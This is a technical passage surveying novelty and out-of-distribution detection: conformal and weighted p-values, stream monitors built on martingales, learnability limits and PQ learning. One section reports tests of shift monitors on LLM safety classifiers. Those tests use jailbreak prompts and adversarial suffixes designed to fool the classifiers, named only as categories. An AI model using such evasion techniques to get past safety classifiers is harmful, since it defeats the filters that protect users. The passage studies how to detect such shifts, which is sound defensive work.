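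The ALOI result is consistent with every guarantee so far, because none of them limits misses. The distribution of novel inputs doesn't appear in the proofs. For example, a detector that gives each input a random score also has valid p-values. It flags 5% of familiar inputs and 5% of novel ones, so its miss rate is 95%.

In *Full conformal novelty detection*, Lee, Popov and Ren (2026) try to find more of the novel inputs when reference data are scarce. They use all the reference data both to train the detector and to calibrate it, and can pick the best model separately for each new input. This can break the positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg proof needs, so they replace p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the input is familiar, so a familiar input's e-value reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. A version of the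 Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values controls the false discovery rate under any form of dependence. One of their applications is finding malicious prompts to a language model, where annotated reference prompts are expensive.

### Why pooling p-values can fail

Many slightly unusual scans can together be strong evidence that a batch contains novel ones. Fisher's combination test pools the p-values of $m$ inputs and raises an alarm when

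$$-2\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_j \;\ge\; \chi^2_{2m}(1-\alpha),$$

where the right-hand side is the level that the sum would exceed with probability $\alpha$ if the p-values were independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1.

In a batch of familiar inputs, the terms from any two conformal p-values have a correlation of $1/(n+2)$. This is tiny for one pair, but a large batch has a huge number of pairs. The variance of the sum is larger than the test assumes by a factor of

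$$1+\frac{m-1}{n+2} .$$

With three test points per calibration point, the factor is about 4, so the standard deviation is twice what the cutoff assumes. A cutoff meant to lie 1.645 standard deviations above the mean is then only 0.82 above it. For large batches the sum is approximately normal, so familiar batches exceed the cutoff 20.5% of the time instead of 5%.

That is still an average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues calculate that for the worst tenth of calibration sets, the false-alarm rate is at least 71.7%. They give an adjusted cutoff that restores an average false-alarm rate of 5%. The corrected p-values also solve the problem, since they are independent once the calibration set is fixed.

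### When familiar inputs drift

A conformal p-value tests the hypothesis that a new input came from the reference distribution. If familiar inputs drift harmlessly, this hypothesis is false for the whole stream. A detector that flags many of the new inputs is statistically right, but people must then review scans that the classifier could have handled.

At the hospital described earlier, 90% of scans are clear and 10% are blurred. If the detector flags 2% of clear scans and 32% of blurred ones, its false-alarm rate is $0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.32=5\%$. At a clinic where half the scans are blurred, the same detector flags 17% of all scans, even though every scan shows only things the classifier has learned.

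Weighted conformal p-values replace the old hypothesis with a new one, that the input came from the familiar population as it is now. Let $P$ be the reference distribution, $Q$ the new distribution of familiar inputs and $w(x)$ the density ratio of $Q$ to $P$ at $x$. The weighted p-value is

$$p_w(x) = \frac{w(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)\,\mathbf 1\{S_i\ge s(x)\}}{w(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)} .$$

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

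To see why it is valid, imagine learning all $n+1$ inputs without being told which one is new. If $z_i$ is the new one, the probability density of the data is $Q$'s density at $z_i$ times $P$'s density at each of the others. That equals $w(z_i)$ times $P$'s density at all $n+1$ inputs. The probability that $z_i$ is the new input is therefore

$$\frac{w(z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} w(z_j)} .$$

Each candidate's weighted p-value is the combined probability of all candidates that score at least as high, which is a running total from the highest score down. The candidates whose running total is at most $t$ have a combined probability of at most $t$, so the new input's p-value is at most $t$ with probability at most $t$.

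In *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2023) developed weighted conformal p-values mainly to select promising candidates, such as drugs likely to bind strongly to a target, and extended the method to novelty detection. They found that weighting can destroy the positive dependence between p-values. The proof that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate then no longer applies, so they proposed another procedure that controls it by computing a separate set of auxiliary p-values for each new input.

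### The circularity in the correction

The weighted guarantee requires the correct density ratio. It also requires that the new familiar population contain only inputs that the reference distribution can produce (its support), because no calibration input could represent any others. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that reweighting cannot correct for regions outside the calibration data's support.

These conditions rule out the novel inputs that the detector is supposed to find. In practice, a maker estimates the density ratio by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs, and the deployment inputs include novel ones. If lymphomas never occur under the reference distribution and make up 1% of the deployment stream, the true density ratio for the whole stream is infinite on lymphomas. As $w(x)$ grows, the weighted p-value approaches 1, so the detector never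 flags them. A more accurate estimate of the ratio makes this worse, because the correction then treats the lymphomas more fully as part of the drift.

The maker could avoid this by estimating the ratio from familiar deployment inputs alone, but that requires separating them from the novel ones, which is the problem the detector was meant to solve.

The maker can partly solve this problem if they know which features can change harmlessly. Jin and Candès describe a test that allows some features to shift and looks for inputs that are unusual given those features. A hospital with older patients than before could compute weights from age alone. A lymphoma in a 60-year-old would then get the same weight as any other scan from a 60-year-old, and would still stand out by its novelty score. Lee and colleagues similarly assume the shift is known when the people who supplied the benign prompts differ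 from the system's general users in recorded ways. Reweighting doesn't help with a new scanner, because there are no calibration scans from that machine to reweight.

### When a few calibration points carry the weight

Even a correct density ratio can leave the detector with little or no ability to flag some inputs. Suppose the calibration set has 90 clear scans and 9 blurred ones, and the system moves to the clinic where half the scans are blurred. Each blurred scan gets a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$ and each clear scan a weight of $0.5/0.9=5/9$, so the calibration weights add up to $9\times5+90\times5/9=95$. A new blurred scan also has a weight of 5, which raises the total to 100, so its p-value is at least $5/100=0.05$. A detector with a 5% level flags it only if it scores above every calibration scan.

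If 80% of the clinic's scans are blurred, a blurred scan's weight is 8 and its p-value is at least 0.08, so the detector can never flag a blurred scan at the 5% level, whatever the scan shows.

A common measure of how far the weights are concentrated is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

At the second clinic it is about 15, so the 99 calibration scans are worth roughly 15 equally weighted ones.

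*Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) analyses this problem and the usual remedy, randomising the p-value. In the example, a blurred scan that scores above all the calibration scans would get a random p-value between 0 and 0.08, so the detector would flag it with probability 0.05/0.08, or 62.5%. The guarantee still holds, but whether the most extreme scan in the stream reaches a pathologist depends on a random draw.

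They tested both methods on nine datasets with a target false discovery rate of 10%. On the five smallest, with 106 to 703 calibration inputs, the weighted method without randomisation found no novel inputs. The unweighted method also found none on four of these five, so weighting wasn't the only cause. On the fifth, a breast cancer dataset called WDBC with 178 calibration inputs, weighting reduced the share of novel inputs found from 28% to zero without randomisation, and from 44% to 9% with it. Weighting made only a small difference on three of the four larger datasets.

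Their own solution fits a smooth curve to the weighted calibration scores and reads the p-value from that curve, so the p-value no longer has a lower limit. It found 35% of the novel inputs in WDBC. But the guarantee becomes approximate and holds only as the calibration set grows, and the method is meant for small calibration sets.

Some of these results are also doubtful, because the chosen detector in 11 of the 20 runs on WDBC was COPOD, which Hennhöfer and colleagues list as incompatible with conformal p-values. The weighted method would fail with other detectors too, because the lower limit on the p-value doesn't depend on the scores. The measured false discovery rates are less reliable evidence.

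### Monitoring a whole stream

Some monitors test whether the stream as a whole has changed instead of judging each input separately. They can be understood as gamblers who bet that the stream no longer looks familiar. A gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and multiplies it by a factor that depends on each new p-value. The power martingale, a standard example, has the fortune

$$M_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon\,p_i^{\,\varepsilon-1}, \qquad 0<\varepsilon\le 1 .$$

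With $\varepsilon=0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the fortune by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. If p-values are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the average factor is 1, so the game is fair and the fortune is called a martingale.

A large fortune is evidence of change because it is hard to get rich in a fair game. Ville's inequality makes this precise:

$$P\Big(\sup_{n} M_n\ge\lambda\Big)\le\frac1\lambda .$$

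A gambler who stops on first reaching $\lambda$ still has an expected fortune of at most 1, so the probability of ever reaching $\lambda$ is at most $1/\lambda$. A monitor that raises an alarm when such a fortune reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A detector that flags 5% of familiar inputs raises about 50 false alarms for every 1,000 familiar inputs.

The disadvantage is that the monitor can be slow to detect a late change. Suppose that after a change, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the logarithm of the fortune grows by about 0.96 per input on average, so a monitor that starts at the moment of change reaches a fortune of 100 after about five inputs. On familiar inputs, however, the logarithm falls by about 0.19 per input on average. If the change comes after 1,000 familiar inputs, the monitor first needs about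 200 inputs to recover its losses. The software of Hennhöfer and colleagues includes a version that spreads its money over bets starting at different times, which makes it more sensitive to late changes and keeps the any-time bound.

A change that affects few inputs is harder to detect. Suppose 5% of inputs are novel and have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.01. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the many small losses on familiar inputs outweigh the rare large gains, so the logarithm of the fortune falls by about 0.08 per input on average and the fortune shrinks towards zero in the long run. With a more cautious $\varepsilon$ of about 0.81, the logarithm rises by about 0.02 per input, and the monitor raises the alarm after about 200 inputs, ten of them novel. An ordinary detector would have flagged each of those ten on arrival. A monitor is therefore most useful for changes that make many inputs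 slightly unusual. Since nobody knows the size of a change in advance, monitors often combine several values of $\varepsilon$.

Ville's inequality also requires each p-value to be valid given all the earlier ones. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that p-values from one fixed calibration set don't automatically satisfy this. If an unlucky calibration set makes small p-values slightly too common, the error never averages out. A monitor that learns from past p-values how to bet would eventually profit from the error and raise an alarm, even though the stream hadn't changed.

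These monitors also respond to harmless drift. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes a 2025 framework by Prinster and colleagues that uses weighted conformal martingales to detect changes while adapting to covariate shift. Betting against weighted p-values lets a monitor avoid raising an alarm as long as the density ratio is correct and reweighting accounts for the change in inputs.

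### A test on safety classifiers

In a single-author preprint from June 2026, Leong tested monitoring and reweighting separately on four safety classifiers, which estimate whether a prompt to a language model is harmful. A later version corrected two errors in the detector's code and repeated the main experiment, and the results barely changed.

The monitor compares the classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with an equal number from the start of the stream. It measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and raises an alarm when the gap passes a threshold set using 50 streams without a shift. The threshold is empirical and has no any-time guarantee.

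Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The shifted prompts came in five types: paraphrases of harmful prompts, translations into Singlish, long conversations, publicly known jailbreaks, and harmful prompts with a suffix designed to fool a classifier. Four classifiers, five shifts, two window sizes and 20 repetitions gave 800 tests.

A test counted as a success if the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. The monitor succeeded in 694 of the 800 tests (86.8%). It raised an alarm in every test, so the other 106 failed because of false alarms, not misses. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts, but the delay varied widely between combinations. Averaged over both windows, the monitor detected the paraphrases after 28 prompts with DeBERTa, a small classifier, and after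 70 with the much larger Llama Guard. It detected the suffixes after 37 prompts with DeBERTa and 28 with Llama Guard.

The 86.8% does not show that the monitor can detect when a classifier has become less accurate. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so a classifier that correctly identified every harmful prompt would also produce a large change in scores. In the long conversations, the software cut off each text after 1,000 characters, and the classifiers received only harmless text for 200 of the 300 examples.

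The false-alarm rate of DeBERTa's monitor rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong tested it on a realistic variety of harmless prompts. The 3,768 prompts came from five sources, including general conversations, programming questions and creative writing. Leong excluded any prompt that the classifier itself had scored as probably harmful, so unfiltered traffic might cause even more false alarms. Leong recommends recalibrating the threshold on representative traffic, which a company can do only after it knows what that traffic looks like.

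For the second part, Leong estimated density ratios from the classifiers' internal representations and used them to reweight prediction sets with a target coverage of 90%. The table gives the coverage for paraphrased prompts.

| Classifier | Before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
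| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Reweighting did almost nothing for three of the four classifiers. Their representations have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, but there were only 300 calibration prompts, so the model that estimates the density ratio could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It estimated that every calibration prompt was extremely unlikely in deployment and gave them all the same minimum weight of 0.1, which is almost equivalent to not reweighting them.

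The effective sample size is low when a few calibration points dominate. Here it was 300 out of 300, so the usual warning sign was also missing. A maker therefore also has to check how many weights have hit the limit.

Compressing the representations to 32 numbers before estimating the density ratio raised coverage on the jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both models. But the improved figures don't show that the guarantee was restored. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the shifted ones counted as harmful, so the mix of correct answers changed along with the inputs, and the density ratio of the inputs doesn't correct for that. Leong also didn't measure the size of the prediction sets. A set that contains both "harmless" and "harmful" always covers the right answer, and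 the system treats it as an abstention, so some of the gain in coverage may have come from abstaining more often.

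## Why the miss rate has no general bound

No sample of familiar inputs can bound a detector's miss rate, because any detector that lets the system answer at all must accept some inputs, and a novel source may produce only inputs that the detector accepts.

### The region a detector accepts

Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. A detector accepts everything from 0 to 0.95 and flags everything else, so its false-alarm rate is 5%. Its miss rate depends entirely on where the novel numbers fall.

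| Novel numbers spread evenly over | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0% |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 25% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 100% |

The last source is far from the familiar one by the usual measure, with a total variation distance of 0.9. Narrowing the last source's interval can bring this distance arbitrarily close to 1, and the detector still flags nothing.

Every detector has this problem, although different detectors may miss different inputs. If a detector flags a share $a$ of familiar inputs, there must be some input that it flags with probability at most $a$. A source that produces only that input has a miss rate of at least $1-a$. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the worst-case miss rate is therefore at least 95%, no better than that of the random detector described earlier.

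These misses are harmless if the classifier is accurate on the missed inputs, but a guarantee on familiar inputs doesn't ensure that. Suppose the classifier is wrong on every number between 0.40 and 0.41 and right on all the others. It still meets the guarantee of at most 1% errors on familiar inputs. On a source that produces only numbers in that range, every answer is wrong and the detector flags none of the inputs.

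*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves a version that holds at every threshold at once. For essentially any score, there are novel distributions whose scores are distributed exactly like those of familiar inputs, so the AUROC is 0.5. In the paper's example, familiar inputs come from a standard two-dimensional normal distribution, and the score is the log-density, which depends only on a point's distance from the centre. The novel source draws points from the same distribution, then flips the sign of one coordinate of each point in the upper left or lower right quadrant, which moves it into one of the other two quadrants. This leaves every distance unchanged, so the score can't be used to distinguish the two sources.

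The theorem concerns detectors that judge one input at a time. Viewed together, 20 of these novel points would leave two quadrants visibly empty, which happens by chance about once in a million times. But a stream monitor that receives only p-values computed from this score would also detect nothing unusual.

### Learning from familiar inputs alone

A narrower aim is to restrict the possible novel sources and let the detector learn from plenty of familiar data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when this can work. They consider a collection of pairs, each consisting of a familiar and a novel distribution. The learner sees $n$ labelled inputs from the familiar distribution of one pair and none from the novel one. It then faces a stream in which an unknown share $p$ of inputs is novel. If the only task is to separate familiar from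 novel, the risk of a detector $h$ is

$$R_p(h) = (1-p)\,a(h) + p\,m(h),$$

where $a(h)$ is its false-alarm rate and $m(h)$ its miss rate. With several classes, wrong labels on familiar inputs count too.

Detection is learnable if the learner's expected risk approaches the lowest risk that any detector in a chosen class could achieve. This must happen at a rate that depends only on $n$ and holds for every pair in the collection:

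$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_p(\hat h_n)\big] - \inf_{h} R_p(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_n, \qquad \epsilon_n \to 0 .$$

If the collection contains every possible pair, detection isn't learnable for any class containing two detectors that disagree about what to flag, because familiar and novel data can overlap. Suppose familiar numbers are spread evenly over 0 to 1 and novel ones over 0.5 to 1.5, so a number between 0.5 and 1 could be either. If 10% of the stream is novel, the best detector accepts numbers in that range and has a risk of $0.1\times0.5=5\%$. If 90% is novel, the best detector flags them. Familiar samples contain no information about the novel share $p$, so no learner can make the right choice in both cases.

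A second theorem shows that detection can remain unlearnable even when the two distributions have disjoint supports, meaning that the regions where they produce inputs have no point in common. Its main condition is that the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can divide into "accept" and "flag" in every possible way. The class must also be able to flag any given input and place no limit on how many inputs a detector accepts. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning, and neural networks typically have one. Fang and colleagues prove similar theorems for AUROC, so the difficulty doesn't come from using risk as the measure.

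Detection is learnable under some conditions. It is learnable, for example, when the number of possible inputs is finite, the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data have disjoint supports, and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take about $10^{7398}$ values. A detector that accepted only exact copies of images it had already seen would eventually work, but no one could collect enough images.

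Another condition limits how concentrated the novel inputs can be. An equal mixture of familiar and novel inputs must have a density between $1/b$ and $b$ over a known, finite input space. With $b=2$, a gap covering 0.1% of the space can contain at most 0.4% of the novel inputs. Under this condition, detection is learnable if the class of detectors has a finite dimension and contains a perfect detector for every allowed pair of familiar and novel distributions.

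A third result covers a finite list of possible familiar distributions, which Fang and colleagues consider realistic because researchers have only finitely many datasets. For a bounded input space, detection is then learnable exactly when each familiar distribution has a single detector that comes close to both the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate against every novel distribution paired with it. The difficulty is then in specifying the list, because a hospital doesn't know in advance which novel distributions to pair with its own scans.

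### Why disjoint supports are not enough

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) ask whether a weaker definition of learning gives better results. Uniform learnability requires a sample size, fixed in advance, that is enough for every pair. Non-uniform learnability requires only that the algorithm eventually stops and then meets its target with high probability. The number of samples may depend on the familiar distribution, and the maker may have no way to know an upper limit beforehand.

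Detection isn't learnable, even in the weaker sense, if the only assumption is that familiar and novel inputs have disjoint supports. Suppose the learner has drawn 1,000 familiar numbers that look evenly spread between 0 and 1. The familiar source might cover the whole interval, or it might leave out a gap one millionth wide, anywhere in the interval, with all novel inputs at a single point inside the gap. A source covering the whole interval would have at most a 0.1% chance of putting any of the 1,000 numbers in that gap, so the samples almost never distinguish the two cases.

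Suppose the learner ends up accepting a share $v$ of the interval on average. Averaged over possible positions of the novel point, its miss rate is about $v$ and its false-alarm rate about $1-v$, so its risk is about

$$p\,v + (1-p)(1-v) \;\ge\; \min(p,\,1-p).$$

If a fraction $p$ of inputs is novel, a detector that never flags anything has risk $p$, and one that flags everything has risk $1-p$. In the worst case, no amount of familiar data lets a detector do better than the better of these two. Garov and Chaudhuri state a slightly lower floor, $p(1-p)$, because their proof counts only the misses, and not the false alarms, when there is a gap. If 5% of inputs are novel, their floor is 4.75% instead of 5%. Their example uses a class of detectors with a VC dimension of 1, so it also refutes a conjecture that Fang and colleagues published in 2022.

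### Accepting only what no novel source could produce

Their positive results use a cautious procedure. The learner considers every pair of familiar and novel distributions in the collection whose familiar distribution could have produced the samples, and accepts an input only if none of the novel distributions in those pairs could produce it. If the true pair is in the collection, the miss rate is zero. But like the earlier strategy of answering only when all consistent rules agree, this procedure may accept almost nothing. If the only assumption is that the familiar and novel distributions have disjoint supports, the learner accepts only exact copies of its samples. Stronger assumptions let it accept more.

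| Assumption | What the detector accepts | Learnable with enough data? | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | exact copies of samples | no | no |
| Novel inputs more than a distance $\tau$ from familiar ones | anything within $\tau$ of a sample | yes | if familiar inputs lie in a region of known size |
| Disjoint supports, smooth novel density | small cells that contain a sample | yes | if familiar inputs lie in a region of known size |
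| Disjoint supports, smooth familiar density | small cells that contain many samples | yes | if familiar inputs lie in a region of known size |
| Disjoint supports, convex familiar support | everything between the samples | only in one dimension | only in one dimension |
| The same, and familiar inputs have a density | everything between the samples | yes | only in one dimension |

If novel numbers are always more than a minimum distance of 0.01 from any familiar one, the detector can accept everything within 0.01 of a familiar sample without missing a novel number. When familiar numbers are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the false-alarm rate averages about 13% with 100 samples and 0.3% with 300.

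In more dimensions, the number of samples grows quickly. If the familiar region has a diameter below $R$ in $d$ dimensions, the proof divides it into at most $M$ small cubes and waits until every cube with a substantial share of familiar inputs contains a sample. To have a risk of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$N = \frac{M}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{M}{\delta}, \qquad M < \left(\frac{2\sqrt d\,R}{\tau}\right)^{d}.$$

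With $R$ ten times $\tau$, a risk of 1% and a $\delta$ of 5%, this gives about 12,000 samples in one dimension and more than $10^{21}$ in ten dimensions. Real data may need far fewer because they can occupy a small part of the space, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

A no-free-lunch theorem shows that no fixed sample size is enough when the size of the region has no known limit. If $3N$ points are all far apart, with $2N$ familiar and $N$ novel, a learner that draws $N$ samples sees at most half of the familiar points and can't tell the rest from the novel ones. Let $p$ be the probability that an input is novel. Flagging all unseen points gives a risk of at least $(1-p)/2$ and accepting them all gives a risk of $p$, so the risk can't be guaranteed below the smaller of the two. The theorem applies whenever the possible pairs of familiar and novel distributions can split arbitrarily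 large sets of points in every way and place their probability freely within their supports. A minimum distance doesn't prevent this in unlimited space, but a bounded region can hold only a limited number of points that far apart.

Assuming the novel density is smooth can bound the miss rate, because it keeps most novel inputs away from familiar ones. Suppose the density can't change by more than 4 per unit of distance. It is zero at every familiar point, so it is at most 0.04 at any input within 0.01 of a familiar point. If the detector accepts only such inputs, and the accepted region has a total length of 1, the miss rate is at most 4%. But smoothness is an assumption about the novel source, and familiar data can't confirm it. A faulty sensor that always returns the same value would violate it.

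Convexity means that anything between two possible familiar inputs is also a possible familiar input. On a line, the detector accepts everything between its smallest and largest samples, and with 199 samples it flags 1% of familiar inputs on average. In two dimensions, if 99% of familiar inputs lie on the edge of a disc, the region between any finite number of samples leaves out almost all of that edge, so the detector flags at least 99% of familiar inputs. Requiring a probability density prevents inputs from lying exactly on the edge, but they can still be concentrated arbitrarily close to it, so no fixed sample size works. Convexity is also implausible for raw images, since a blend of two photographs is a double exposure.

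### What a generative model can guarantee

A generative model seems to avoid some of these problems because it estimates the familiar distribution itself. If the familiar and novel distributions have disjoint supports and the model is exact, it gives every novel input a density of zero and detection is perfect. Zhang and colleagues consider disjoint supports a reasonable assumption for pairs such as CIFAR-10 and house numbers, since nobody would expect a CIFAR-10 sample to be a house number. They also call the assumption untestable. On this view, models trained on CIFAR-10 give house numbers high likelihoods because they estimate the CIFAR-10 distribution incorrectly.

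Zhang and colleagues direct this argument against a rival explanation. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposed that novel images can have a high density and still lie outside the "typical set", where almost all samples fall. If so, the supports of the familiar and novel distributions overlap, and even an exact model can't separate them perfectly. An exact model may also do worse than an inexact one, as in the earlier example with two normal distributions. Zhang and colleagues treated one trained model as the true source of familiar images and trained a second model on 40,000 images from it. The second model fitted those images less well but detected celebrity faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96 for the true density.

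A small error in a model's probabilities can make detection fail completely. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 novel ones. A model wrongly gives 1% of its probability to the novel images, spread evenly. Each novel image then gets a probability of $0.01/10{,}000 = 10^{-6}$, and each familiar image gets $0.99\times10^{-6}$. Every novel image is more probable under the model than every familiar one, so using probability to detect novel images gives an AUROC of zero. Yet 99% of the images the model generates are familiar ones, and its average log-likelihood on familiar images is only 0.01 below that of the exact model. With 100 novel images instead of 10,000, an error of 0.01% would be enough to give each novel image about the same probability as a familiar one.

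A developer who tests a generative model only on familiar images learns almost nothing about its miss rate. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* describes a plausible cause of misses. A normalizing flow trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing because it had learned local correlations between pixels that aren't specific to clothing.

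The usual fix is to divide an input's density under the familiar distribution by its density under a stand-in for the novel one. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend such likelihood ratios as a principled method rather than just a fix. The earlier argument from Bayes' rule supports them, but the ratio is optimal only for the novel distribution the detector's designer has chosen, and Zhang and colleagues point out that every such choice sacrifices detection of some other distribution. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by deriving detector features from an assumed novel distribution, so that different assumptions lead to different features.

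### Does benchmark success show that real data are benign?

Detectors do much better on many benchmarks than these theorems would suggest. Garov and Chaudhuri think that real data may have helpful properties and that benchmarks test average cases, whereas in the theorems an adversary chooses the pair. They concede that their positive results don't explain why detectors succeed across varied applications. Fang and colleagues match far novelty to the minimum-distance condition, under which they say a nearest-neighbour detector can succeed. They suspect that some near-novelty benchmarks involve overlap, and they leave open when near novelty is detectable.

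The reply is reasonable for far novelty. If digits and photographs were far apart in the network's features, we would expect near-perfect separation. But that result is evidence about the pairs researchers chose to test, while a guarantee needs the condition to hold for every source the system may meet. The inputs also have to be far apart in the features the detector uses. In the earlier experiment with aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, even though the images were different.

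A maker could test the minimum-distance condition in two steps. Using only familiar data, the maker first chooses $\tau$ and a store of familiar images, then measures the share of new familiar images that lie farther than $\tau$ from every stored image. If that share stays high as the store grows, the detector flags too many familiar images to be useful at that $\tau$, whatever novel inputs look like. The second step is to collect images from a new source and measure their distances from the store. More images can only lower the smallest distance observed, so testing can refute the claim that all novel images are at least $\tau$ away but can't prove it. However, if 300 independent images from the source all lie farther than $\tau$ from the store, the maker can say with 95% confidence that the detector would miss at most about 1% of that source's images.

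Extending this to untested sources requires sampling the sources themselves. If they were independent draws from a population, testing 59 without a failure would show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of sources in that population fail. Few makers could find 59 types of scanner to test, and next year's models are not random draws from this year's.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest changing the problem by giving the learner a batch of unlabelled inputs from the deployment stream, so that it would not have to infer from familiar data alone what novel inputs might look like.

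## Abstention guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

A system that has a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs can limit its errors on any test distribution, even one an adversary chose. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved the first guarantee of this kind for general classes of rules. Their system abstains on inputs whose correct answer the training data don't determine, if those inputs make up a substantial part of the batch. It doesn't try to recognise novel inputs.

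For any detector fixed in advance, some novel source produces only inputs that the detector accepts. This system avoids that problem because it selects where to abstain after receiving the batch, so its treatment of one input depends on the others in the batch.

### What PQ learning promises

Let $P$ be the reference distribution, $Q$ the test distribution and $f$ the rule that gives each input its correct label, which is one of two. The learner receives $n$ labelled inputs from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from $Q$. It returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it will answer. Two rates describe the result:

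$$a_P = P_{X\sim P}(X\notin S), \qquad e_Q = P_{X\sim Q}(X\in S \text{ and } h(X)\neq f(X)).$$

The first is the false-alarm rate, and the second is the share of test inputs that receive a wrong answer. A learner PQ-learns a class of rules if, given enough data and a reasonable running time, it achieves

$$a_P + e_Q \le \epsilon \quad\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta$$

for every $P$, every $Q$ and every correct rule $f$ in the class.

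It may seem strange to count errors on the test distribution but abstentions on the reference distribution. However, no learner can promise to abstain rarely on every test distribution. If every test input is one whose label the training data leave open, the only safe choice is to abstain on all of them. The abstention rate on $Q$ does have a limit relative to the size of the shift:

$$a_Q \le a_P + TV(P,Q).$$

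The system abstains on at most a share $a_P + TV(P,Q)$ of inputs from the test distribution $Q$, where $a_P$ is its false-alarm rate on the reference distribution $P$. One can draw inputs from $Q$ by drawing from $P and replacing a share $TV(P,Q)$ of the draws. The system refuses at most a share $a_P$ of the original inputs and, in the worst case, all the replacements. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a total variation distance of 0.3, it abstains on at most 31% of test inputs. A second bound is often tighter. At the same false-alarm rate, refused inputs that are at most five times as common under $Q$ as under $P$ make up at most 5% of all test inputs.

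### Looking for rivals

The algorithm, called Rejectron, has four steps:

1. Fit a classifier $h$ that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Among the rules in the class that agree with $h$ on every training input, find the one that disagrees with $h$ on the largest share of the test batch.
3. If that share is above a tolerance $\epsilon$, abstain wherever this rival and $h$ disagree.
4. Repeat with the test inputs that remain, and stop when no rival disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch.

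Suppose a disease is present exactly when some measurement lies between two unknown limits. The sick patients in the training data measured between 4.0 and 6.0, and the nearest healthy ones measured 3.5 and 6.4. The classifier $h$ labels patients sick if they measure from 4.0 to 6.0. Another rule could extend that range almost to 3.5 and 6.4 without contradicting any training label. If 150 of 1,000 test patients measure between 3.5 and 4.0 or between 6.0 and 6.4, that rule disagrees with $h$ on all 150, and the system abstains on them. Its other predictions are correct, because all the rules that fit the training data, including the true one, agree there.

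The batch matters more when none of the 1,000 training patients is sick. The classifier then labels everyone healthy, but the sick range could lie in any gap between neighbouring training measurements, including the gaps below the lowest and above the highest. With a tolerance of 2%, the system abstains in every gap that contains more than 20 of the 1,000 test patients. The sick range lies within a single gap, so at most 20 of the remaining answers can be wrong.

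If the test patients are familiar, this causes almost no false alarms. If we sort all 2,000 patients by their measurements, a gap can contain more than 20 test patients only if at least 21 in a row come from the test batch. The probability of this is at most $2^{-21}$ for any particular gap. There are 1,001 gaps, so the probability that the system abstains on anyone is at most about 0.05%. A stricter system that answers only when all consistent rules agree would refuse every patient whose exact measurement was not in the training data.

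### Why the guarantee holds

The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The correct rule $f$ agrees with every training label, so it is one of the possible rivals. If the inputs that $h$ still answers and gets wrong made up more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, $f$ would disagree with $h$ on them, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round removes more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, so there are at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

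To bound false alarms, suppose we draw $2n$ familiar inputs and split them at random into a training set and an untouched test set, each of size $n$. Rejectron never abstains on a training input, so it can abstain on a given region containing $s$ of the $2n$ inputs only if all $s$ landed in the test set, which happens with probability at most $2^{-s}$.

This has to hold for every region the algorithm could choose. A class with VC dimension $d$ can label $2n$ inputs in at most $(2n)^d$ ways. The classifier and its $T$ rivals determine the region, so there are at most $(2n)^{d(T+1)}$ possibilities. Multiplying this number by $2^{-s}$ and requiring the result to be at most $\delta$ limits the share of false alarms to

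$$\frac1n\left(\frac{2d}{\epsilon}\log_2(2n)+\log_2\frac1\delta\right).$$

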